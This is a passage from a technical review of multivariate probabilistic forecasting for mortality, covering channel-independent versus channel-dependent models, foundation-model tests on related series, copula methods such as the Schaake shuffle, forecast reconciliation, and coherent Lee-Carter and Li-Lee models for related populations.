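This method is called the lasso, and with λ = 0 it is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, more coefficients become exactly zero, so the model becomes sparse, meaning that each country depends on only a few others. Ridge regression penalises the squared coefficients instead, which makes them all smaller but rarely zero, and the elastic net combines both penalties. To choose λ, the forecaster fits the model to the earlier years with several values of λ and keeps the one that best forecasts the later years.

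Another option is to restrict the model in advance. If each country depends only on its own past and on the past group average, the model has 80 lag coefficients instead of 1,600. If errors are correlated only through one common factor, each country needs a loading on that factor and its own variance, which makes 80 numbers instead of 820. Fosdick and Raftery went further and built all their correlations from a few characteristics of each pair of countries. These restrictions can be wrong, but sixty years of data are too few to estimate the full model reliably.

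### The debate over channel independence

Machine learning researchers have had a similar debate about neural networks. They call each series a channel. A channel-dependent model forecasts each series from the past values of all the series, while a channel-independent model uses only that series' own past values.

*The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (Han, Ye and Zhan, 2023) compared forecasts with and without channel independence, using seven algorithms and nine datasets that covered electricity, traffic, weather, exchange rates and influenza. Channel independence reduced the error of almost every algorithm by at least 20 percent on average. It lowered the mean absolute error by more than 10 percent in 92 cases and raised it by more than 10 percent in 3.

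They attribute this to changes in the series between the training and test periods. They found that the autocorrelations of individual series often differed considerably between the two. A channel-independent linear model depends only on the average autocorrelation over all series, which changed less. Channel-dependent models can represent more relationships, including ones that no longer hold when the forecast begins.

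However, the channel-independent models in the study leave the other series out of the inputs and also share one set of parameters across all series, which gives them many more training examples per parameter. Part of their advantage may come from this sharing, so the comparison doesn't show that the other series contain no useful information.

Some data clearly contain such information. The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) gives electricity demand in neighbouring regions and traffic on connected roads as examples. In *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a new channel-dependent model on traffic data and simulated physical systems with strong links between series. The channel-independent version of their model and earlier channel-dependent methods had squared errors 61 to 178 percent higher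 on average. Since the earlier channel-dependent methods also used the other series, the way a model combined them mattered a great deal.

It is also hard to tell which series matter. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, distinguish series that are correlated with the target, series that improve a forecast and series that a trained model relies on. In data from 307 traffic sensors, the ten sensors most correlated with a target one step ahead were almost entirely different from the ten most correlated 48 steps ahead. Choosing inputs separately for each forecast length improved a simple regression in 21 of 32 tests, by 5 percent on average. They also restricted a neural network called iTransformer to a few inputs per series, and choosing them separately for each forecast length reduced its error by only 0.2 percent on average compared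 with using the same inputs for every length.

The network did use the other series, since replacing their histories with ones from other dates raised its error by 16 percent on average. But the importance rankings of the same inputs were almost unrelated across three neural networks. Choi, Park and Cho had more success by keeping the forecast of a channel-independent model and letting the other series correct it only within a limit. This reduced the error in 12 of 16 tests.

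These studies measure the accuracy of central forecasts and don't test calibration. Their datasets also have far more observations than mortality data. The shortest dataset in the comparison by Han and colleagues has 966 weekly values, while a country with sixty years of annual death rates has sixty. Having so few observations strengthens the case for simple or channel-independent models of mortality, at least when forecasting single countries over short periods. But over several decades, separate forecasts for similar countries can drift implausibly far apart, which is one reason to model their mortality jointly.

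### Five foundation models and related series

Several recent time series foundation models accept related series as inputs. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five such models (Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t0 and CITRAS-FM) make good use of them. Most of the tests used simulated data, so the best possible forecast was known. The researchers also fitted simple statistical models to the history the models were given, to check that it contained enough information to find the relationship between the series.

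In one test, the target was a delayed copy of another series with added noise:

*Y*(*t*) = 0.8*X*(*t* − *L*) + 0.6*ε*(*t*).

The delay *L* was 8 or 16 steps and the forecast covered the next 8, so the history already contained every value of *X* that the forecast needed. The target's own past was useless for forecasting it. A model that ignored *X* could still be calibrated, but its intervals would have to be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as wide as the best possible ones.

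In another test, the target followed a slowly changing hidden state, and each related series was a noisy measurement of the same state. This resembles several countries whose death rates reflect a common trend. The table shows how much of the possible reduction in error each model achieved, first from seeing *X* and then from having sixteen noisy measurements instead of one:

| Model | Copy delayed by 8 steps | Copy delayed by 16 steps | Sixteen noisy measurements |
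|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 82% | 59% | 25% |
| TimesFM-3 | 2% | 1% | 85% |
| TiRex-2 | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| t0 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| CITRAS-FM | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Fitted sparse regression | 97% | 97% | 37% |

Among the foundation models, only Chronos-2 made much use of the delayed copy, which a sparse regression fitted to the same 512 steps of history recovered almost completely. TimesFM-3 was the best foundation model with the noisy measurements, though a fitted statistical model with a hidden state did slightly better, at 91 percent. No foundation model did well on both tests, so a good result on one kind of relationship is weak evidence of a good result on another. Seeing *X* could reduce the error by about 40 percent, but fifteen extra measurements of the hidden state could reduce it by only 3 percent.

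A third test used brief events, such as a spike in one series followed by a rise in the target after a fixed delay. The history contained nine examples of the event. With no delay, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 reproduced about half of the expected response. With a delay of 16 steps, Chronos-2 reproduced 34 percent and TimesFM-3 only 4 percent, and at 64 steps both were below 1 percent. The other three models stayed below 5 percent at all of these delays, while a regression fitted to the history stayed near 70 percent.

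Irrelevant series made some forecasts worse. Choi and colleagues gave the models one useful series, a noisy measurement of the hidden state, and then added fifteen unrelated ones. The error rose by 1.4 percent for Chronos-2 and 1.0 percent for TiRex-2, which cancelled nearly two-thirds of what Chronos-2 had gained from the useful series and almost all of what TiRex-2 had gained. TimesFM-3 was unaffected. The error of the sparse regression rose most, by 2.6 percent, so shrinkage does not guarantee protection against irrelevant inputs. Even fifteen exact copies of the useful series, which add no information, raised the error of Chronos-2 by 1 percent.

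Calibration suffered most when the models relied on their own forecasts of a related series. Choi and colleagues used three real tasks: forecasting electricity demand with temperature, wind power with wind speed, and shop sales with customer numbers. First, each model forecast both series directly from their histories. Then the researchers gave it the median of its own forecast for the related series, as though those future values were known, and had it forecast the target again. For wind power, the 80 percent intervals contained this share of outcomes:

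| Model | Direct forecast | Using its own median forecast of wind speed | Using 100 simulated wind-speed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 72% | 46% | 65% |
| TimesFM-3 | 72% | 26% | 73% |
| TiRex-2 | 84% | 31% | 80% |
| t0 | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| CITRAS-FM | 53% | 34% | 44% |

Coverage fell for every model on all three tasks. In the wind-power task, the central forecasts became slightly more accurate, but the intervals became far too narrow. TiRex-2's intervals shrank to about a ninth of their former width because the model treated an uncertain wind speed as certain. Feeding back the median of each block in a long forecast causes the same problem.

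The last column shows the results of simulating 100 paths for wind speed, forecasting the target separately for each path and combining the forecasts. Over the three tasks, this method raised coverage in all 15 combinations of model and task, but in 14 of them coverage remained below that of the direct forecast.

Relying on a related series is also risky if the relationship breaks down. In a simulated test, the related series had followed the target closely in the past, but its future values were unrelated to the target. Coverage of 80 percent intervals fell to about 45 percent for Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. A fitted statistical model did no better, so this weakness is not specific to neural networks. When the related series had been useless in the past too, coverage stayed close to 80 percent because the models had learned to give it little weight.

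A mortality forecast based on smoking rates or national income can understate uncertainty in two ways. A single assumed path for income leaves out the uncertainty about income itself, so forecasters should run the mortality model on many simulated paths. Even then, the prediction intervals can be too narrow if the link between income and mortality weakens.

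## How dependence is built into a joint forecast

A forecaster can build correlations into the model that produces the forecasts, or make the marginal forecasts first and then join them into sample paths. Someone who needs only one total can sometimes avoid estimating the correlations.

### Forecasting the total directly

The simplest method is to add up the past values of all the series and forecast the sum as a single series. The past fluctuations of the sum reflect every correlation between its parts. Suppose life expectancy in 50 equal countries has yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.2 years and a correlation of 0.1 between countries. The shocks to the average then have a standard deviation of 0.07 years, and an estimate of it from sixty years of data has a standard error of about 9 percent. From the same data, the estimated correlation for any one pair of countries has a standard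 error of 0.13, which is larger than the correlation itself.

The method works less well for totals or averages over time. To forecast the average over the next ten years, a forecaster could use past ten-year averages as the series, but sixty years of data contain only six that don't overlap.

Direct forecasts can also miss changes in the composition of the total. If two countries have 50 million people each, and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other stays constant, their total population initially grows by 1 percent a year. Fifty years at that rate would bring the total to 164 million, but the two countries will have 185 million people because the growing country makes up an increasing share of the total.

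A direct forecast also covers only one quantity. An insurer that later needs the gap between two countries, or the total for a smaller group, has to build another model, and forecasts from separate models usually aren't arithmetically consistent.

### Full multivariate models

A forecaster can answer all these questions with one set of sample paths from a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts each country from the past values of all the countries. To simulate a path, the forecaster draws one shock per country from the shocks' estimated joint distribution, calculates next year's values, and repeats this for each later year.

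Even a small VAR can produce complicated correlations. Suppose country X follows Y with a delay:

*X*(*t*) = 0.7*X*(*t* − 1) + 0.3*Y*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

*Y*(*t*) = 0.7*Y*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*)

The shocks *e* and *u* are independent and have the same variance. One year ahead, the forecast errors for X and Y are uncorrelated. Because shocks to Y gradually reach X, the correlation is 0.14 two years ahead and eventually rises to 0.33. Y's error one year ahead also has a correlation of 0.24 with X's error two years ahead, but X's error one year ahead is uncorrelated with Y's error two years ahead.

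Simulating every path with the same estimated coefficients leaves out the uncertainty about those coefficients. In a random walk with a yearly shock standard deviation of 0.2 and sixty years of data, the estimated drift has a standard error of 0.026 a year, which adds up to 0.77 after thirty years. A 95 percent interval at that horizon that ignores this error is 18 percent too narrow and contains only 89 percent of outcomes. Forecasters can include the error by drawing a new set of coefficients for each path from their estimated distribution and keeping it for the whole path.

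The main obstacle is again the large number of coefficients. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) used a VAR as a baseline for neural models and scored the forecasts for the sum of all series. The VAR beat every neural model on exchange rates, but its error score was more than 50 times that of the best neural model on road traffic and more than 500 times on Wikipedia page views.

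State-space models reduce the problem by adding structure. They treat the observed death rates as noisy measurements of hidden quantities, such as each country's underlying level and trend. The forecaster decides which hidden quantities share shocks, estimates their current values and joint uncertainty (usually with an algorithm called the Kalman filter), and simulates them forward. These models handle missing years and poor data well. But if the forecaster gives every country its own trend with independent shocks, the model omits the correlation between countries, as separate models would.

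### Common factors and independent remainders

A factor model attributes all correlation between series to a few shared influences. With one factor, the error for country *i* is

error*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × *f* + *rᵢ*,

where *f* is the shared factor, λ*ᵢ* measures how strongly country *i* responds to it, and *rᵢ* is a remainder that is independent of all the others. If *f* and every error have variance 1, the correlation between two countries is the product of their λs. Simulation is simple: the forecaster draws one value of *f* for all countries and then a separate remainder for each.

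A single factor is often not enough. In Fosdick and Raftery's fertility model, the correlation is 0.46 between France and Germany and between Argentina and Chile, but 0.11 between France and Argentina. If the countries within each pair respond equally, a single factor can reproduce the two high correlations only with λ = 0.68 for all four countries, which also gives France and Argentina a correlation of 0.46. A worldwide factor with λ = 0.33 plus a separate factor for each region with λ = 0.59 reproduces all three correlations. A model with too few factors leaves real correlations in the remainders but treats the remainders as independent.

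Neural models that forecast many series often use this structure for correlation between series at the same time, but assume that errors are independent over time. Zheng and Sun removed that assumption by letting the factors be correlated from one step to the next. Since each factor affects many series, this also produces lagged cross-correlations. The strength of the correlation can vary, for example with the time of day.

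The model can then use its latest errors to correct its next forecast. Suppose a factor has a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next, and the latest errors show that it was two units above its mean. Its expected value at the next step is one unit above the mean, so the forecast for each series shifts by that series' λ. Knowing the factor's latest value also reduces the variance of its next value by a quarter.

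Zheng and Sun added this method to two neural models and tested them on nine datasets. The score for the sum of all series improved by an average of 14 percent for GPVar, a recurrent network, and 7 percent for a Transformer. It improved on eight datasets for GPVar and seven for the Transformer, but worsened by 72 percent for GPVar on exchange rates and by 37 percent for the Transformer on traffic. One possible reason is that all the factors must share the same correlation over time, which can only be positive. Zheng and Sun found that the model tends to learn the weakest correlation among the series.

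### Reordering samples by historical ranks

The remaining methods for building sample paths start from finished marginal forecasts. Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced the Schaake shuffle in 2004 for forecasts of rain and temperature. It reorders the samples from each marginal forecast so that their ranks match those of past observations.

Suppose a forecaster has four samples of next year's deaths in country A (97, 99, 101 and 103 thousand) and four for country B (47, 49, 51 and 53 thousand). The forecaster also has the deaths in both countries for four past years. The numbers in brackets are ranks, from lowest to highest:

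| Past year | A then | B then | Unrelated samples (A + B) | Reordered samples (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 (2) | 44 (3) | 97 + 49 = 146 | 99 + 51 = 150 |
| 2 | 95 (3) | 43 (2) | 99 + 53 = 152 | 101 + 49 = 150 |
| 3 | 99 (4) | 49 (4) | 101 + 47 = 148 | 103 + 53 = 156 |
| 4 | 90 (1) | 41 (1) | 103 + 51 = 154 | 97 + 47 = 144 |

In past year 1, A had its second-lowest value and B its third-lowest. The first reordered path therefore combines A's second-lowest sample, 99, with B's third-lowest, 51. The other rows work the same way.

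Each country still has the same four samples, so neither marginal forecast has changed. But the correlation between the two countries has risen from 0 to 0.8. The average total is still 150, but its standard deviation has risen from 3.2 to 4.2. The standard deviation of the gap between A and B has fallen from 3.2 to 1.4.

To include correlation over time, the forecaster uses multi-year blocks of past data as templates. For a ten-year forecast of forty countries, each template is a ten-year block of data for all forty. For each country and each year within the block, the forecaster ranks the values across blocks. This can preserve leads and lags between particular countries without a formula for them.

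However, the method needs many relevant blocks. Sixty years of death rates contain six separate ten-year blocks and only two thirty-year blocks. Choi and colleagues take overlapping blocks if there are too few separate ones, and reuse blocks if there are still too few. Overlapping blocks provide more templates but little new information. *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2025) notes that the shuffle can produce any number of samples if the historical record is long enough.

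A trend in the data causes another problem. If death rates fall steadily in two countries, the earliest block has the highest values in both and the latest has the lowest. The shuffle then makes the two countries' forecasts almost perfectly correlated, even if the errors around the trend are unrelated. A mortality forecaster should therefore take the ranks from past forecast errors instead of death rates.

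The original method also ignores current conditions. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, call this a major limitation for weather forecasts. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) instead chooses past dates when the forecast was similar to today's. Another version chooses the dates whose observations best fit the current marginal forecasts.

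### Ensemble copula coupling

Ensemble copula coupling takes the ranks from simulations of the future instead of from history. A weather centre runs its computer model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The model represents the physical links between places and times fairly well, but its forecasts for single places are often biased or too narrow. Schefzik and colleagues describe how to correct the marginal forecasts and keep the links:

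1. Correct the forecast for each place, time and weather variable separately.
2. Draw as many values from each corrected forecast as there were model runs.
3. Give the highest value to the run that had the highest original value at that place and time, the second highest to the next run, and so on.

This needs almost no extra computing, which matters because a weather forecast can involve hundreds of millions of values. A demographer could do the same with sample paths from a mortality model whose intervals are too narrow. The procedure would widen the intervals but keep the pattern of correlation, including any mistakes in it. If the original model treated countries as independent, they would still be independent in the corrected paths.

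*Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) reports that comparisons of the two methods have often found similar performance. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* tests several versions of both on German weather stations. The reference method is a version of the Schaake shuffle. At 24 stations with both wind and temperature data, the standard methods had energy scores for the links between stations within about 2 percent of the reference. Treating the stations as independent made the score 8 percent worse. In larger tests on wind or temperature alone, assuming independence worsened the energy score by 9 percent and the variogram score by 27 to 29 percent. For these data, including some realistic correlation mattered much more than the choice of method.

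The same study then improves the ranks by trial and error. An algorithm starts from historical ranks, tries 50,000 swaps of two ranks at a single station, and keeps each swap that improves the scores on past forecasts. In the larger tests, this improved the energy score by another 1 to 2 percent and the variogram score by 5 to 8 percent. Few independent outcomes are available for mortality, so such a search could easily fit chance patterns.

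### Gaussian copulas

A Gaussian copula replaces the historical templates with a matrix of correlations. To build one sample path, the forecaster draws a normally distributed number for each series and year, using the chosen correlations. The forecaster then converts each number to a probability and looks up that percentile in the marginal forecast. For example, a draw of 1.0 converts to 84 percent, so the path gets the 84th percentile of the forecast for that country and year. The marginal forecasts can have any shape, because only the intermediate numbers are normal.

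Forty countries and thirty years give 1,200 values and 719,400 correlations between them. Choi and colleagues avoid estimating each one by combining two much smaller matrices. One contains the same-time correlation *rᵢⱼ* between each pair of series. The other contains the correlation over time, which follows the AR(1) pattern. Multiplying them gives

correlation between series *i* in year *s* and series *j* in year *t* = *rᵢⱼ* × φ^|*s* − *t*|.

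The forty countries then need 780 correlations between series and a single φ. With *rᵢⱼ* = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, the correlations are:

| | Same year | Two years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 1 | 0.64 |
| Different countries | 0.5 | 0.32 |

For two countries, the forecaster can simulate two independent AR(1) series with the same φ. Country A uses the first series. Country B uses 0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times the second, which gives it the required correlation with A in every year.

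Under this structure, the two correlations together multiply the variance of a total by the product of their separate effects. In the earlier examples, a correlation of 0.1 between 50 countries multiplied the variance by 5.9, and φ = 0.7 over ten years multiplied it by 4.2. Together they multiply it by 24.5, so a 95 percent interval that ignores both contains only 31 percent of outcomes if the errors are normally distributed.

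### What this copula cannot represent

The product formula makes leads and lags symmetric, so the correlation between A this year and B in two years must equal the correlation between B this year and A in two years. The formula therefore can't reproduce the VAR example, in which Y leads X. If one country's errors exactly repeat another's from the year before, but the two are uncorrelated within the same year, the formula gives them a correlation of zero at every lag. A Gaussian copula with a full correlation matrix could represent this relationship, but the forecaster would need enough data to estimate the matrix.

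All the series also have to share the same φ, and the correlation between two series has to be the same one year ahead and thirty years ahead. The AR(1) pattern itself can be wrong for mortality. In a random walk, the errors one and two years ahead have a correlation of 0.71, because the second error is the first plus a new shock of the same size. The errors 29 and 30 years ahead have a correlation of 0.98. The AR(1) pattern would give both pairs the same correlation. A forecaster who expects errors to accumulate should instead use the random-walk correlations, which are √(*s*/*t*) for years *s* < *t*.

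In a pandemic, countries are most alike when mortality is most extreme. Correlated normal draws can't reproduce this, even with a better correlation matrix, because the dependence between them weakens in the extremes. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that a second country passes its threshold when the first does falls from 56 percent for one-in-ten thresholds to 26 percent for one-in-a-thousand thresholds, and it keeps falling towards zero as the event becomes rarer.

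A Student-t copula makes joint extremes more common by dividing all the normal draws on a path by the same random number, so some paths are extreme in every series. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance that one series is extreme given that another is extreme levels off at about 49 percent as the threshold becomes more extreme. The copula still treats high and low extremes alike, although no event lowers mortality as suddenly as a pandemic raises it. There have also been too few pandemics to estimate such behaviour well.

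### Copulas for foundation models

Baron and colleagues use a Gaussian copula for one series at a time. They estimate φ from the correlation between consecutive values in the series' history. Their foundation models forecast only a few percentiles for each step, such as every tenth from the 10th to the 90th, so Baron and colleagues interpolate between these and extend the distribution beyond the outer ones.

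The alternative is to feed each simulated step back into the model, as DeepAR does, which requires a new run of the model for every step of every path. On daily data from a forecasting competition, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as this approach with Chronos-Bolt, 72 times with TiRex and 100 times with TimesFM. Its paths had similar or better variogram scores, and its marginal forecasts were often better, especially at longer horizons, because feeding simulated values back into the models let small errors build up.

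The fixed-marginal experiment by Choi and colleagues covers both correlations. Its 14 tasks include electricity, weather, COVID-19 and economic data. With 100 paths, the scores improved by these percentages compared with independent draws:

| Correlation added | Variogram score across time | Variogram score across series | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 21.6 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Between series | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
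| Both | 21.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Historical ranks (Schaake) | 20.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

All three foundation models already used the related series as inputs for their marginal forecasts, but this didn't make the copula unnecessary. The specific correlation assigned to each pair of series also mattered. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the estimated correlations gave a better variogram score across series than using the average correlation for every pair. They also beat the same correlations randomly reassigned to the wrong pairs on 12 tasks.

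Including both correlations improved the score across time on all 14 tasks, but improved the score across series on only 11. The score across series became clearly worse on two tasks, by 9 percent for weekly new COVID-19 cases in the United Kingdom and by 4 percent for quarterly economic data from the United States.

Both of these tasks had short histories, as mortality data do. Four of the 14 tasks had between 73 and 106 past observations. On those four, adding both correlations made the score across series 2 percent worse on average but improved the score across time by 35 percent. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a forecaster with sixty years of data should be more confident about adding persistence than about estimating a separate correlation for every pair of countries.

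An average gain can also include a large loss on one task. In the score for the overall mean, including correlation over time brought an average gain of 10 percent, which fell to 7 percent when correlation between series was added. On one air-quality task, which had only three test forecasts, including both made the score almost twice as bad as assuming independence. Without that task, the average gain from including both would be 15 percent.

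Both studies estimate the correlations from the past values of the series. Death rates share a strong trend, so a mortality forecaster should use past forecast errors for the correlations too, or at least remove the trend first.

### Learning whole paths

*PathFM* uses a neural network to generate values for all series and future dates together. During training, the network receives mixtures of real futures and random noise, and learns which direction to move each mixture to bring it closer to the real future. To make a forecast, it turns pure noise into a complete path in one or two steps. Another draw of noise gives another path. The network learns the correlations from the training data, so the user doesn't have to choose a copula.

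The benchmark for this model combines six scores for paths, including the energy and variogram scores and the scores for the total, the maximum and the date when a series first passes a threshold. A combined score of 0 means no improvement over repeating the last season, and 1 is perfect. Over 94 tasks, PathFM scored 0.546 and TimesFM-3 with an AR(1) copula scored 0.545, a difference well within what chance could produce. TimesFM-3 scored 0.492 with independent draws and 0.474 assuming perfect correlation.

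These overall scores also depend on the marginal forecasts, which were better for TimesFM-3 on the same collection of tasks. Another test therefore kept all of PathFM's simulated values for each date and changed only how they formed paths:

| How the values form paths | Score |
|---|---|
| PathFM's own paths | 0.552 |
| AR(1) copula | 0.532 |
| Independent draws | 0.467 |

Compared with independent draws, the AR(1) copula gave about three-quarters of the improvement that PathFM's own paths gave. The remaining quarter is statistically clear, so the network learned something about correlation over time that one number per series can't represent.

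PathFM had the largest advantage when the models were given only 64 past values, scoring 0.434 against 0.403 for TimesFM-3 with the copula. A copula has to estimate φ from that short history, while PathFM can rely on patterns learned from its training data. Learned patterns could help with mortality, where histories are about as short, but only if death rates behave like the series in the training data.

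The evidence is weaker for correlation between series. On 35 tasks, PathFM had a variogram score of 0.1407 (lower is better), compared with 0.1415 for TimesFM-3 with a copula over time and series. That difference could be due to chance. Intervals meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contained 86.5 percent, so they are somewhat too narrow.

### Reconciling totals with their parts

Forecasters often produce separate forecasts for countries and for their total. Reconciliation adjusts these forecasts so that they add up. Suppose the central forecast is 100 thousand deaths for country A, 50 thousand for B and 155.6 thousand for the two together. The forecast total is 5.6 thousand higher than the sum of the country forecasts. If the error variances are 4, 4 and 14.4, and the three errors are independent, the best adjustment divides this difference in proportion to the variances. It raises A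 to 101 thousand and B to 51 thousand, and lowers the total to 152 thousand.

Probabilistic reconciliation applies this idea to whole distributions. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), which describes software for the task, distinguishes two main methods. The Gaussian method assumes normal errors and adjusts the forecasts' means and variances with formulas. The sample-based method adjusts simulated values, for example by making the parts of each path add up. This method can also make net migration sum to zero on every path.

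A joint forecast can add up correctly and still be miscalibrated. The adjustment above assumed that the error in the direct forecast of the total was independent of the errors in the forecasts of A and B. Under that assumption, combining the direct forecast with the sum of the forecasts for A and B reduces the variance of the total to 5.1. But if an influenza epidemic kills more people than expected in both A and B, both forecasts of the total will be too low by about the same amount. If their errors are almost identical, the true variance is still about 14.4, and the reconciled 95 percent interval contains only 76 percent of outcomes.

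Reconciliation therefore needs the correlations between the errors of all the original forecasts, including those for the totals. Forecasters usually estimate these correlations from past errors, and the estimates are imprecise when there are few past errors. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) deals with this additional uncertainty.

A direct forecast of the total can also help choose a copula for the parts. In the example, independent errors in A and B would give the total a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The direct forecast has a variance of 14.4, and the difference of 6.4 implies a correlation of 6.4/8 = 0.8 between A and B. With many countries, the same calculation gives only an average correlation, which is enough for the total but not for the gap between two particular countries. The calculation also requires good intervals for both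 the total and its parts. If the interval for the total is too wide, the implied correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1.

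## How mortality models keep related populations from drifting apart

Many mortality forecasts for single countries use a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. If a forecaster fits it separately to each country, the forecast death rates usually drift further apart every year, even for countries whose death rates have been similar for decades. In a coherent forecast, the ratio between two populations' death rates at a given age does not grow or shrink without limit.

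### The Lee-Carter model

The model describes death rates at all ages with one yearly number:

log *m*(*x*, *t*) = α(*x*) + β(*x*) × κ(*t*) + ε(*x*, *t*).

Here *m*(*x*, *t*) is the death rate at age *x* in year *t*, and α(*x*) is the average log death rate at that age. The period index κ(*t*) summarises the level of mortality in year *t*, β(*x*) is the change in the log death rate at age *x* when the index rises by 1, and ε is the residual. If β is 0.01 at age 65 and the index falls by 2, the death rate at 65 falls by about 2 percent.

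Doubling every β and halving every κ would give the same death rates, so forecasters require the βs to add up to 1 and the κs to add up to 0, as *Unifying mortality forecasting model* explains. To fit the model, they subtract each age's average and use a singular value decomposition to find the age pattern and yearly index whose product comes closest to the remaining numbers.

They usually forecast the index as a random walk with drift:

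κ(*t*) = κ(*t* − 1) + *c* + *e*(*t*),

where the drift *c* is negative if mortality is falling and *e*(*t*) is the year's shock. Since one index moves every age, a shock to it raises or lowers death rates at all ages together.

### Why separate forecasts diverge

Li, Chan and Zhou, in *Semicoherent Multipopulation Mortality Modeling*, fitted separate Lee-Carter models to men in the United States and in England and Wales, using data from 1901 to 2010. The two populations' forecast death rates at age 55 move steadily apart. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-population mortality modelling*, found the same divergence at age 65 in century-long forecasts from separate models for the G7 countries. Dengsoe and Jarner (2010) consider such divergence between industrialised countries highly implausible because their mortality has been so similar.

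Separate forecasts for men and women can also cross. Men have higher death rates than women, but if male mortality has recently fallen faster, extending both trends will eventually put men's death rates below women's. *Multipopulation mortality modelling and forecasting* (Lam and Wang, 2021) gives this as a reason to forecast the sexes together.

To see where the divergence comes from, suppose that populations A and B have the same β at every age. Their drifts are *c*_A and *c*_B, and their yearly shocks have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. After *h* years, the gap between their indices has changed by an average of (*c*_A − *c*_B) × *h*, and

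variance of the gap = 2(1 − ρ)σ²*h*.

Positively correlated shocks reduce the variance of the gap between populations, but that variance still grows without limit unless ρ is exactly 1. The correlation also has no effect on the difference in drift. The average gap grows in proportion to time, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, so the difference in drift eventually dominates.

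Different age patterns also cause divergence. If β at age 65 is larger in A than in B, the same falling index lowers A's death rate at that age by more each year than B's.

The estimated difference in drift may be partly due to chance. Suppose that the death rate at age 65 has fallen by 2.0 percent a year in A and 1.5 percent in B, and that the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percent in each population and a correlation of 0.5. With sixty years of data, the estimated difference of 0.5 percentage points has a standard error of 0.26. The true difference could therefore be close to zero, but separate models project the full 0.5 points indefinitely.

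### Li and Lee's common factor

In 2005, Nan Li and Ronald Lee proposed a joint model in which all populations share one long-term trend and each has its own temporary deviation from it:

log *m*ᵢ(*x*, *t*) = αᵢ(*x*) + *B*(*x*) × *K*(*t*) + *b*ᵢ(*x*) × *k*ᵢ(*t*) + εᵢ(*x*, *t*).

*Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model* applies it to fifteen populations in these steps:

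1. Calculate each population's average log death rate at each age, αᵢ(*x*).
2. Average the log death rates over all populations and fit a Lee-Carter model to the result. This gives the common age pattern *B*(*x*) and the common index *K*(*t*).
3. Subtract the averages and the common trend from each population's log death rates. Fit a single age pattern and index, *b*ᵢ(*x*) and *k*ᵢ(*t*), to what remains.
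4. Forecast the common index as a random walk with drift.
5. Forecast each population's own index with an AR(1) model, so that deviations fade.

The common trend has the same effect on every population, so it disappears from the difference between two of them. Leaving out the yearly noise ε, the log of the ratio between their death rates is

αᵢ(*x*) − αⱼ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ(*x*) × *k*ᵢ(*t*) − *b*ⱼ(*x*) × *k*ⱼ(*t*).

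The averages are constants. If the shocks to a population's own index have standard deviation *s*, the error in that index *h* years ahead has variance

*s*² × (1 − φ²ʰ) / (1 − φ²),

which never exceeds *s*²/(1 − φ²). If both populations have the same φ and *s*, both *b*s equal 1 and the deviations are independent, the variance of the gap can't exceed 2*s*²/(1 − φ²), however long the forecast.

For the two populations in the example, assume that the death rates at age 65 are equal today. In the Li-Lee version, the common trend falls by 1.75 percent a year, and each population's deviation starts at zero with φ = 0.9. Half of the variance of each year's shock comes from the common trend and half from the population's own deviation. The forecasts one year ahead therefore have the same uncertainty as in the random walks, with a correlation of 0.5. The table gives B's death rate as a multiple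 of A's, with the 95 percent range in brackets, treating the drifts as known:

| Model | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random walks, independent shocks | 1.16 (0.86–1.57) | 1.65 (0.95–2.87) |
| Random walks, correlation 0.5 | 1.16 (0.94–1.44) | 1.65 (1.11–2.44) |
| Random walks, correlation 0.9 | 1.16 (1.06–1.28) | 1.65 (1.38–1.96) |
| Li-Lee | 1.00 (0.91–1.09) | 1.00 (0.91–1.09) |

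With a correlation of 0.9 between their shocks, the random walks give a higher probability that the populations will diverge, and the forecast range after 30 years no longer includes equal death rates. Adding correlated shocks to separate Lee-Carter models without changing the drifts can therefore make an implausible forecast look more reliable.

The Li-Lee model also changes each population's own forecast. After 30 years, its forecast interval for the log death rate in A is 23 percent narrower than the random walk's, because half of each year's shock eventually fades. The correlation between the two populations' forecast errors rises from 0.5 after one year to 0.85 after 30 years, as the common trend accounts for a growing share of the uncertainty.

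In its official projections, the UN uses a coherent Lee-Carter model to convert its life expectancy forecasts into death rates by age (Clark, 2026, *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*).

### A stricter definition of coherence

By a common definition, forecasts for two populations don't drift apart if the ratio between their death rates approaches a constant. *Clustering Country-Level All-Cause Mortality Data* (De Araújo, Gormley and Murphy, 2025) uses it in its review. The definition works for central forecasts, but on a simulated path new shocks arrive every year, so the ratio never settles.

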